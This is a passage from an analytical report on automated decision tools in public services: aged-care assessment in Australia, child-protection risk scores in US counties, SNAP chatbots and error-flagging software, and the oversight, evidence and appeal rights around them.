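The government objected that assessors would have unlimited discretion and that the old inconsistency would return. Rae put the cost at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and said that waits would grow by about five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated. Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". If that number were 10,000, even the lower estimate would come to A$600,000 per person, so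 the estimate must assume that assessors would raise the levels of many people. The government regards this as excessive generosity, while Allman-Payne takes the cost as a sign that the tool was designed to save money. Neither side can show that it is right without an independent measure of people's needs.

A limited override can still be useful. The software already prompts for a reason, so the department could audit a sample of overrides and look into assessors who use them far more often than colleagues with similar clients. This would limit the inconsistency and give the department a record of cases where its formula fails.

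The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives. In August the Senate went further and voted to scrap the automated assessments, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation*, but the tool stayed in use. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry was due to report on 24 November 2026. Its interim report called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee also found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and driving up costs, and that older people were ending up in hospital before they got support. The tool is unlikely to be the only cause. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws alongside long waits, co-payments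 and rising prices.

The government's alternative is expected to begin in January 2027. A delegate who thinks the tool has not captured someone's complex circumstances will then be able to refer the case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who can change the outcome. This restores human judgement only in exceptional circumstances. It also moves the final decision from a clinician who may have met the person to the department that manages the budget. The older person depends on the delegate to start the process, at least in the version Rae described in July. The Older Persons Advocacy Network wants independent advocates to have a role and says the appeals route needs to be clearer.

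The new route will also need staff. If delegates escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the System Governor would receive 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day. The System Governor heads a large department and could not read that many files, so other officials would have to review most of them. Those officials would need clinical knowledge and the authority to depart from the formula. A separate independent review of the classification and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027, after the new route has opened.

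## Child protection: risk scores shown to caseworkers

In several US counties, child protection workers see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. Unlike aged-care assessors in Australia, they can disregard the score. Researchers have recorded these workers' meetings and run randomised trials, so there is unusually good evidence about how workers use such scores. There is much less evidence about what families learn about the scores.

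### From a phone call to a number

Each year, US child protection agencies handle about four million calls, involving about a tenth of the country's children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one large Colorado county handles them. About three-quarters of its reports come from people legally required to report suspected abuse or neglect, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker records the allegation, and a team of about five social workers usually discusses it the next weekday morning. They read the allegation, look up the family's history and either *screen in* the report, which means sending an investigator, or *screen it out*. The county screens in about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally.

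The score comes from records that the authorities already hold. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research centre at Auckland University of Technology, developed the county's tool. It works like this:

1. The developers took about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014 and noted which children the authorities had removed from home within two years.
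2. They used these records to fit a logistic regression. This gives each fact about a family a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A technique called LASSO sets the weights of the least useful facts to zero.
3. For each new report, the software calculates *p* for every child in the household and places each child in one of 20 risk bands. The screen lists every child's score and gives most prominence to the highest.

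The model can use several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The developers left out race, ethnicity and disability. When the model compares a random child whom the authorities later removed from home with a random child whom they did not, it gives the removed child a higher risk score about 76% of the time.

The 20-point scale is easy to misread. Within two years, the authorities remove only about 14% of children who score 15, although that score looks high. Even at the top score of 20, the figure is 48%. The screen shows these percentages in a corner, but workers seem to have discussed only the score.

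### What the score predicts and what the law asks

The team must decide whether the caller's account meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect, which generally involves harm or a substantial risk of imminent harm. The model does not use the current allegation. A child with no history may get a low score even when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history may get a high score of 20 when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as maltreatment. The county should not investigate in that case, so a high score alone cannot justify sending an investigator.

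Removal is also an official decision and only an indirect measure of harm. If the authorities used to remove children too readily from a certain kind of family, the model will rate similar families as riskier. Leaving out race doesn't fully solve this, because a family's earlier reports can reflect how readily people report families like it, as well as actual harm to a child.

The other available outcomes have faults too. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania at first also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Later versions dropped this because a high score did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* by the county's Department of Human Services (2024). For Douglas County in Colorado, the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020) tried four outcomes before choosing removal from home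 within 24 months.

Before building the Douglas County tool, researchers there scored old reports and found that staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and screened in many of the lowest-scoring. Some of this may have been poor judgement, but Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern in the county they studied and explain how careful workers could produce it. The current allegation often matters more than the family's history, and many high-scoring children already have an open case. Within the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

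### Allegheny County's defaults

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first automated tool of this kind in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool does more than show a number. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of any report alleging abuse as defined by statute, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, most of which concern neglect. A call screener recommends how to handle each one, and a supervisor approves the recommendation. At both ends of the scale, the software replaces the number with a default.

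| Household | What the screener sees | Default | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve screening out |
| Scores below 11 and no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Screen out | No special approval |
| All others | The highest score in the household | None | Does not apply |

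For a time, a technical glitch made the tool display some incorrect scores, and some early research used this to study how screeners responded. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Screeners could look up the same records that the software used, so they had grounds for doubting the result. This is some of the best evidence that human review can work, although screeners still followed some of the wrong scores.

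*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the county's actual decisions with those it would have made by following the tool automatically, and concludes that workers reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended to use the tool without people.

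One study compared racial gaps before and after the tool's introduction, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. After its introduction, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both changes were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default usually applies.

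The two findings are compatible. Workers using the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the tool would alone, and also more equally than they did without it. But the screening result holds only if nothing else changed the racial gap at the same time. Vaithianathan also develops these tools, so a replication by researchers who did not help develop them would be valuable.

### Inside the meetings

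Cheng and colleagues had asked workers about their decisions afterwards. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied the discussions themselves. Douglas County filmed 52 team meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and the researchers transcribed the 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores. The teams that could see them discussed each report first, then considered its score when making their final decision.

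Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. When the score agreed with their view, they noted this and moved on. The researchers saw nobody question a score that matched, so a wrong score that supported a wrong decision would have gone unnoticed.

Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They had to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 seemed to favor neither choice. This was partly a problem with the display, because a middling score does not mean a middling chance of removal. In Douglas County, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those scoring 20 had only a 35% chance.

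When a score surprised them, workers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old problems, or could not take into account a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. In one case they thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent, although the child was temporarily living with a new step-parent. These reasons were often good. But some workers believed the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not, and this meant they could correct for something that had never affected the score.

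Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but looked again at some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a child who already had an open report scored 20, and the team contacted the colleagues handling that report about a new allegation of sexual abuse. Across the sample, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

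The count of two changes in 207 reports understates the tool's influence because only some teams could see a score. The recordings come from one county, early in the tool's use, and workers knew that researchers were watching. The recordings show how workers reasoned, but they cannot show whether children would have been safer if teams had followed the scores more often.

The meetings were part of a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025). As Eiermann and colleagues summarise it, teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter. The trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children, partly because of the pandemic. It also randomised teams each day, so a family reported twice could have a score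 on one occasion and none on the next.

### Fewer injuries without following the score

Grimon and Mills avoided this by randomising households in their own trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams could see the scores of households in the treatment group, and those households stayed in the group if someone reported them again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

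The researchers then tracked the children's outcomes through statewide hospital records, which the model had never used. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the group with scores, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also showed a statistically significant improvement, but the researchers had not specified the index in advance.

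The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. With scores available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without them. The children whom teams screened out later had fewer harmful outcomes, so the teams had also become better at recognising who did not need a visit.

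In their meeting notes, teams with scores wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised the family's history, which may have left them more time to think about the current allegation. This could explain the improvement, which came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty. But perhaps any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the history.

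The trial offers weaker evidence on race. Among lower-risk children, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others when they could not see the score, but the rates were similar when they could. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but that result came from a statistical error. The corrected estimates still point towards smaller gaps but are not statistically significant.

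Another trial shows that officials sometimes do act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors use scores to decide which cases need closer attention. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that it widened racial disparities.

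### A score that appeared only in the morning

In another large county in the western United States, screening teams could see scores in the morning but, because of a technical limitation, not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the tool's effects in about 130,000 observations of reported children from 2020 to 2023. They report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and, when teams did screen in such families, more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. The effects were small and faded over time.

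The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main estimates use between about 6,800 and 22,800 observations. Timestamps from before the December 2021 launch were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell which earlier meetings took place in the morning. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams screened in 37%, but without the earlier figures, nobody can say how much of this difference existed before the launch.

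Workers' recorded use of the tool rose while its effect faded, which suggests that they had not lost interest in it. They may, however, have kept opening the screen out of habit, or learned to anticipate the scores and so needed the screen less. The model may also have become less accurate. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the benefit was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters. It disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter, probably because the researchers could follow them for only a short time.

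### Is an ignored score safe?

Automation bias appears in these studies, though less than one might expect. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children whose predicted risk was just below and just above the cutoff between an orange "high" label and a red "very high" one. Teams were somewhat more likely to investigate those just above it, although the two groups had almost the same risk. In a study of a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of workers who had screened calls before the hotline adopted the tool. This does not prove that the newer workers deferred to the tool, but a county with high staff turnover could gradually lose the people most willing to disagree with it.

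A score that workers mostly ignore can still do harm. Both decisions that changed in the Douglas County recordings led to more scrutiny of a family, and the larger trial there also found slightly more investigations of high-risk families. If workers react only to high scores, the tool will add investigations without reducing them for other families. Some of the extra investigations may protect a child, but others will be unnecessary and put a family through stress and sometimes trauma.

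Agencies cannot judge whether a risk score helps by counting how often workers follow it. In the Grimon and Mills trial, teams investigated children at roughly the same rate whatever their score, so the tool would have appeared unused, but children did better when teams had it.

Researchers disagree about whether workers should follow the score more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a policy based on the score would have performed better than the county's staff. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with access to the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure success. Haim and Vaithianathan judge decisions by whether they predict removal, which is what the developers trained the model to predict. By that standard, a team that investigates a family and prevents a removal by arranging help has made a mistake. Hospital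 records are a fairer test because neither the model nor the agency produces them, though they miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit.

### What parents can find out and dispute

Investigators in Allegheny County and in the Grimon and Mills trial do not have access to the score, so parents are unlikely to hear about it from the official who visits them. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) also reports that nobody outside Allegheny's intake unit sees the score. Withholding it protects families from an investigator who arrives already expecting to find serious problems, but it also means the investigator cannot explain how the score affected the decision to visit.

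When the team screens out a report, the family often never learns that anyone made it. The family has no investigation to dispute, but the report may count against them later. Suppose a neighbour makes two false reports about a family and the team rightly screens out both. A year later, a teacher reports a bruise. The neighbour's reports may raise the family's score, and the parents cannot correct records they do not know about. Old reports can also matter without software. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan describe, two screened-out reports within 12 months are one ground for sending a new report to a screening team.

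Parents who did learn their score would still struggle to challenge it. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the full list of facts available to the model is public, but the county and the developers have agreed to keep secret which of them the model uses. Even the workers were not told why a particular score was high or low. The published descriptions of screening in these counties include no step at which parents see the score or check the data behind it. Parents also have little recourse because they cannot change how often other people have reported them.

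According to CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article by a technology vendor, families in Allegheny County worried that diagnoses from health records were raising their risk scores without any evidence of maltreatment. The article says their concerns led to a US Department of Justice review in 2023. A complaint about the type of data may change which data a county uses, but it doesn't correct a wrong entry in one family's file.

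Parents are better placed to dispute what follows an investigation, because an investigator's finding, or a court's order to remove a child, should rest on evidence about the family's present situation, which parents can answer without knowing the score. Even if they defend themselves successfully, they have still been through the investigation. When a formal investigation in Haim and Vaithianathan's county upholds an allegation, the person usually goes on a state registry, which can bar them from certain jobs.

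Details of a report may reveal who made it, so counties have reason to be careful about telling families more. They could still tell parents at the first visit that a score was available when the team decided to investigate. They could also show parents the dates and outcomes of earlier reports without naming the callers, and correct any mistakes before the software calculates another score.

### Who answers for a departure from the score

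Allegheny County requires a supervisor to approve screening out a report with a high score, which makes responsibility for departing from the score fairly clear. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the team must decide unanimously, so several people share responsibility and no single person has to justify departing from the score.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every "high" or "very high" score by default, unless the team gives its reasons for overriding that default. As in aged care, written reasons could reveal where the model fails. The disadvantage is that investigating would become easier than explaining a decision not to, even when the allegation falls below the legal threshold.

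Workers already have reasons to be cautious. If a team screens out a child with a score of 19 and someone later hurts the child, the file will show that the team had a warning. An unnecessary investigation is much less likely to make the news. In one Douglas County meeting, Eiermann and colleagues heard workers say they worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score", although the county had told them that the score did not require any particular action. Managers could reassure them by reviewing unnecessary investigations as well as missed cases.

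Douglas County gave every team member three hours of training, which did not cover the technical details. Usually one person in the room could explain the scores, but others admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, training included examples of cases where following the score would be wrong. Such examples are probably more useful to a caseworker than an explanation of LASSO.

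The records also have gaps. When teams in that trial could see a score, they left it out of their notes in up to 27% of cases, so a later reader could not tell whether the team had looked at it. In Douglas County, some reports that arrived after 5 pm never received a score. Haim and Vaithianathan could use only 22,804 of their 129,479 observations to study supervisors, partly because the county had no record of who attended some meetings. An audit trail should at least show whether a score existed and whether the team saw it.

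In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a full review team has four members and discusses up to four reports an hour, so each report takes at least one staff hour. Replacing the team with one person and a score would save most of that time, but it would also remove the discussion in which colleagues can point out what the score leaves out.

### Language models that read the case file

Language models can use the caller's account and the caseworkers' notes, which the models behind these scores cannot. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could bring out contextual information about families that may help child welfare workers make better-informed decisions. It also warns against using the models blindly in a field where there is often no clear right answer to check them against.

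In one test, the researchers searched case notes, both by hand and with a language model, for references to the goals in families' existing service plans. They found that goals change during a case, so the written plan can be a poor guide to progress. Suppose a mother's plan includes a weekly parenting class, and her caseworker later agrees to home visits instead. A model that searches the notes for the class would find no progress, even though she has done everything her caseworker asked.

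Language models could also make errors harder to spot at the screening stage. Douglas County's workers had reason to doubt a score because it did not reflect the report in front of them. They would lose that reason if a language model summarised the report. Someone would have to read the original to notice that the summary had left out, for example, a child's explanation for a bruise. Reading a report now takes a team about four and a half minutes.

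## Food assistance: chatbots that advise caseworkers and claimants

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), also known as food stamps, helps about 37 million people in the United States buy food. Its rules are intricate. For example, a 70-year-old can deduct the cost of travelling to the doctor, which lowers her countable income and might raise her benefit, but a 40-year-old with no legally recognised disability cannot deduct any medical costs. A caseworker at a nonprofit may need to know rules like this for a dozen programmes, so a chatbot that answers questions about them could be a great help.

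Caseworkers often ask a chatbot about a rule because they don't know it, so a wrong answer is harder to spot than a wrong risk score, which child protection workers could check against the report in front of them. If a caseworker relies on a wrong answer, the client may never apply, or may report their income incorrectly and have to repay benefits later.

### An experiment with planted errors

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how caseworkers respond when a chatbot is wrong. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average and help people apply for SNAP, while government staff decide the applications.

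The researchers used a language model, GPT-4, to draft 770 multiple-choice questions based partly on federal data about common SNAP errors. Experts who had audited SNAP cases revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. Each caseworker then answered 45 questions without using Google or any other tool.

Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance and chosen the most helpful correct ones and the most plausible wrong ones. They gave each of the 94 caseworkers between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions to simulate chatbots with ten levels of accuracy, from 100% to 53%.

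| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%. Even the worst chatbots helped on average, but near-perfect ones helped only slightly more than those in the middle group, because caseworkers rejected many correct suggestions. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%.

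The averages also hide the harm that wrong suggestions did. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could compare all three conditions:

| Share of correct answers | Easy (4 questions) | Medium (11) | Hard (20) | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% | 19% |
| With no suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% | 38% |
| With a correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% | 73% |

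On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct answers from 75% to 30%. This is automation bias, since caseworkers would mostly have known the answer themselves. Yet they also ignored good advice, and both problems seem to come from being unable to tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. A general warning to be sceptical might therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

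The suggestions didn't save time either. The typical time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, and in real use caseworkers would also have to type the question.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half reflected their daily work. About 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are also busy and distracted on the job, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

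### How accurate a tool needs to be

These results allow a rough estimate of the accuracy at which a chatbot starts to help. If it is right with probability *q*, caseworkers' expected score is *q* times their score with correct suggestions, plus (1 − *q*) times their score with wrong ones. The break-even point is where this equals their score without help. For easy questions:

85.4*q* + 29.7(1 − *q*) = 75, so *q* ≈ 0.81

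To avoid making caseworkers less accurate, a chatbot therefore has to be correct about 81% of the time on easy questions, 56% on medium questions and 17% on hard ones. The 81% estimate is imprecise because it rests on four questions, but the pattern suggests that one pass mark for overall accuracy isn't enough. Before release, a deployer should find out which questions its staff already answer well and test the chatbot on those separately.

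A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles inspired the study. On 89 of the questions, the chatbot scored 85% when it chose from a list of answers, but 76% when it answered in its own words, as it would in practice. Its mistakes may have been mostly on hard questions, so these scores don't prove that it would do harm on easy ones. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that perhaps caseworkers should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

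If caseworkers asked an 85% accurate chatbot 1,000 questions like the 35 in the second table, about 300 clients would get a correct answer they would not otherwise have received. But caseworkers would also see 150 wrong suggestions and give a wrong answer in about 122 of those cases, compared with 93 if they had worked alone. The chatbot would help far more people than it harmed, but someone would have to find the roughly 29 clients who got a wrong answer because of it.

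### Support after release

A chatbot that passes every test can still start giving wrong answers overnight if the law changes. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal tax and spending law signed on 4 July 2025, stopped households from counting internet costs towards their housing expenses. According to the US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP nationally, this change took effect as soon as the law was enacted. The law also made many groups of immigrants ineligible for SNAP.

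Ordinary benefits software has the same problem. An official of Franklin County, Ohio, said that the state's system could not be updated quickly for the changes, Agri-Pulse reported. The county's roughly 300 SNAP case managers had to do much more of the work by hand. An office that relies on a chatbot needs enough trained staff to work by hand when the chatbot is out of date.

A SNAP chatbot needs at least the following service support. The division of work is a suggestion, and the deployer and the provider should settle it in a contract before release.

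| Task | What it involves | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Updating rules | Replace the old policy on the day it changes, or block questions about it | Agency policy staff supply the rule; the provider installs it |
| Retesting | Repeat a fixed set of questions after every change to the rules or model | The provider runs the test; SNAP experts mark it |
| Logging | Record each question, answer, date and policy version | The provider, with full access for the deployer |
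| Correcting past advice | Find and contact people who may have received a wrong answer | The organisation that advised them |
| Training | Practise with real errors and learn to check the rule itself | The deployer |
| Access to a human | Give caseworkers a policy specialist and clients someone to call | The deployer |

Retesting a chatbot would take about 128 hours of expert time, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person, if two experts each spent five minutes checking every answer in a 770-question test. After a rule change, they could check only the answers it might affect, but a new version of the model could change any answer.

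Correcting past advice also depends on what the organisation logs. From an anonymous log, staff could see that the chatbot gave a wrong answer but not who received it. Logging a case number with each question would let them find the affected case without putting the client's name in the chatbot's records.

Citations could help caseworkers find errors in a chatbot's answers if they have time to read the sources. Government Executive (2026) reported on a pilot by the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic, in which a tool answers SNAP policy questions with cited sources and suggests next steps. The caseworker still makes the decision. Gosciak and colleagues are still studying whether citations improve accuracy.

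### When a chatbot speaks to the public

People who ask a chatbot directly have no caseworker to catch its mistakes. New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners follow the law. Ho and colleagues report that it wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The city kept it online after journalists exposed such errors in 2024. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

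The Social Security Administration expanded an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. The agent handles some requests itself and passes other callers to staff. This can shorten queues, but a caller who never reaches a person may have gotten an answer or may have given up. The agency would need to check the answers, as the US tax authority has long done on its phone line.

Ho and colleagues point out that these chatbots make it harder to separate general guidance from advice about a particular claim, which agencies have usually reserved for civil servants. For example, "You must report wages" is general guidance, but a claimant who describes their own wages and asks what to report will take the reply as advice about their claim.

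In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada refused him a refund because its actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after booking. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

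The ruling does not bind other courts, and a SNAP claimant would probably find it much harder to win. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a US government employee gave a retired worker outdated advice about how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The retiree followed it and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because wrong advice could not entitle him to federal money that the law did not allow. If courts treat a benefits chatbot in the same way, claimants will bear much of the cost of its mistakes, so agencies have a stronger duty to find and correct them.

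### Why states want fewer payment errors

States are also using AI to check SNAP cases before paying benefits, and the 2025 law gave them a strong financial reason to do so. The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but from October 2027 most states must pay a share that depends on their *payment error rate*, the percentage of benefits paid above or below the correct amount. The shares below come from ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026).

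| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Over 10% | 15% |

States can use their payment error rate for either 2025 or 2026. In 2025 only nine states were below 6%, and the national rate was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments, according to USDA (2026). Missouri, at 8.7%, would owe about $150 million a year. States with rates of at least 13.34% get at least one extra year before they have to pay, so a state at 14% could pay nothing during that time while a state at 13% pays the maximum share.

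Small differences in a state's payment error rate can be very expensive. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that Michigan's rate was 9.89% and that its share could cost $300 million. If the rate had been just over 10%, the bill would have been about $450 million. The rates are estimates from a sample of cases, as Brookings points out, so chance could determine whether Michigan owes another $150 million.

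Supporters want states to take more care with federal money. AEI (2026), a conservative think tank, notes that the national rate averaged 6.6% from 2017 to 2019, so a much lower rate is achievable. But the same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters in October 2026. Each additional caseworker now costs a state 50% more, which makes software look attractive.

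*Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators from both parties released a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone the sharing of benefit costs until fiscal year 2030. The bill is not yet law. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, objects that federal taxpayers would keep paying for states' mistakes (*Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, Times Republican, 2026).

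### How AI flags create work for recipients

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks cases for possible errors before a caseworker approves them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that it carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors. That is less than $9 per review, though a state official called it "a massive improvement". If $300 million is 10% of Michigan's yearly benefits, $150,000 is about 0.02% of what the state pays in a quarter. The saving could be several times larger, because an uncaught error may repeat every month.

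Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that ranks cases by their risk of error. SAS said the product helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same technology, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning.

All these sums are for finding errors, but someone still has to work out which records are correct. Suppose the tool flags a mismatch between a cleaner's payslips and the income on her form. A caseworker may be able to resolve this by calling her employer. If the caseworker instead asks for three months of payslips and a letter, the cleaner has to do that work. If she misses the deadline, the agency may deny her benefits even though she is eligible. This is a *procedural denial*, meaning one based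 on missing paperwork rather than income.

The main error rate doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly denies, so such denials can make a state look more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a state pays out $1 million in SNAP benefits with $90,000 in errors, a rate of 9%. Households with irregular earnings receive $200,000 of the benefits and account for $50,000 of the errors. If new paperwork drives away half of these households, payments fall to $900,000 and errors to $65,000. The error rate drops to 7.2% and the state's bill falls from $100,000 to $45,000, although nobody's payment has become more accurate.

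A separate federal measure covers denials, and Ho and colleagues cite it to report that agencies decided nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. CBPP, a progressive think tank, argues in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that the law encourages states to improve their rates by denying help to eligible people. Enrolment fell by nearly 5 million in the year to March 2026, but this is not evidence that AI tools caused denials. In *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026), Scripps News attributes the decline to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and backlogs.

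Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked whether MiCARA makes more mistakes with complicated applications or those from people who speak English as a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan says its staff remain responsible for every decision. This responsibility protects applicants only if staff have time to investigate a flag before demanding more documents.

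### Testing before adoption

Ho and colleagues consider evaluation part of due process and argue that adopting AI without it probably also violates administrative and procurement law. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) call for human oversight at every stage, from deciding whether to use a system to retiring it. They argue that people who receive benefits should have a say throughout, and that overseers need the time, training and power to change or stop the system. They acknowledge that research has not yet shown which oversight methods work best for benefits, or what the training should cover.

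The main objection is that all this delays help, and a family waiting for food money may be better off with an imperfect tool than with no decision. APHSA (2024), which represents state human services agencies, describes chronic staff shortages and urgent pressure to process SNAP cases quickly and accurately. Ho and colleagues take the objection seriously, noting that during much of 2020 more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for benefits, and that one state said AI had cleared its huge backlog in a month. They also describe contradictory federal rules on automation, which can force states to choose between missing deadlines and breaking rules about which decisions civil servants must make.

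But a basic test need not take long. The 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles spent about 38 seconds on each question, or roughly 60 hours in total, though writing and checking the questions took additional work. An agency could reuse such questions and try the tool in one office while the others carry on as before.

Error-flagging tools need a different test because the harm may come after the flag. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to watch for growing backlogs, slower decisions and more procedural denials. It also advises them to review the most error-prone parts of cases, since checking every case isn't feasible. Michigan could ask experienced staff to review a random sample of MiCARA's flags and try to resolve each one without contacting the household, then publish how many flags were wrong.

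## Inspections: algorithms that choose whom to check

Many agencies use algorithms to choose which people or businesses to inspect. At that point the agency has officially made no decision and accused no one, so it sends no letter with reasons and there is nothing to appeal. Even the European right to an explanation is hard to invoke, because it depends on a decision. But an inspector may still visit the person, or staff may freeze a payment while they look into the claim.

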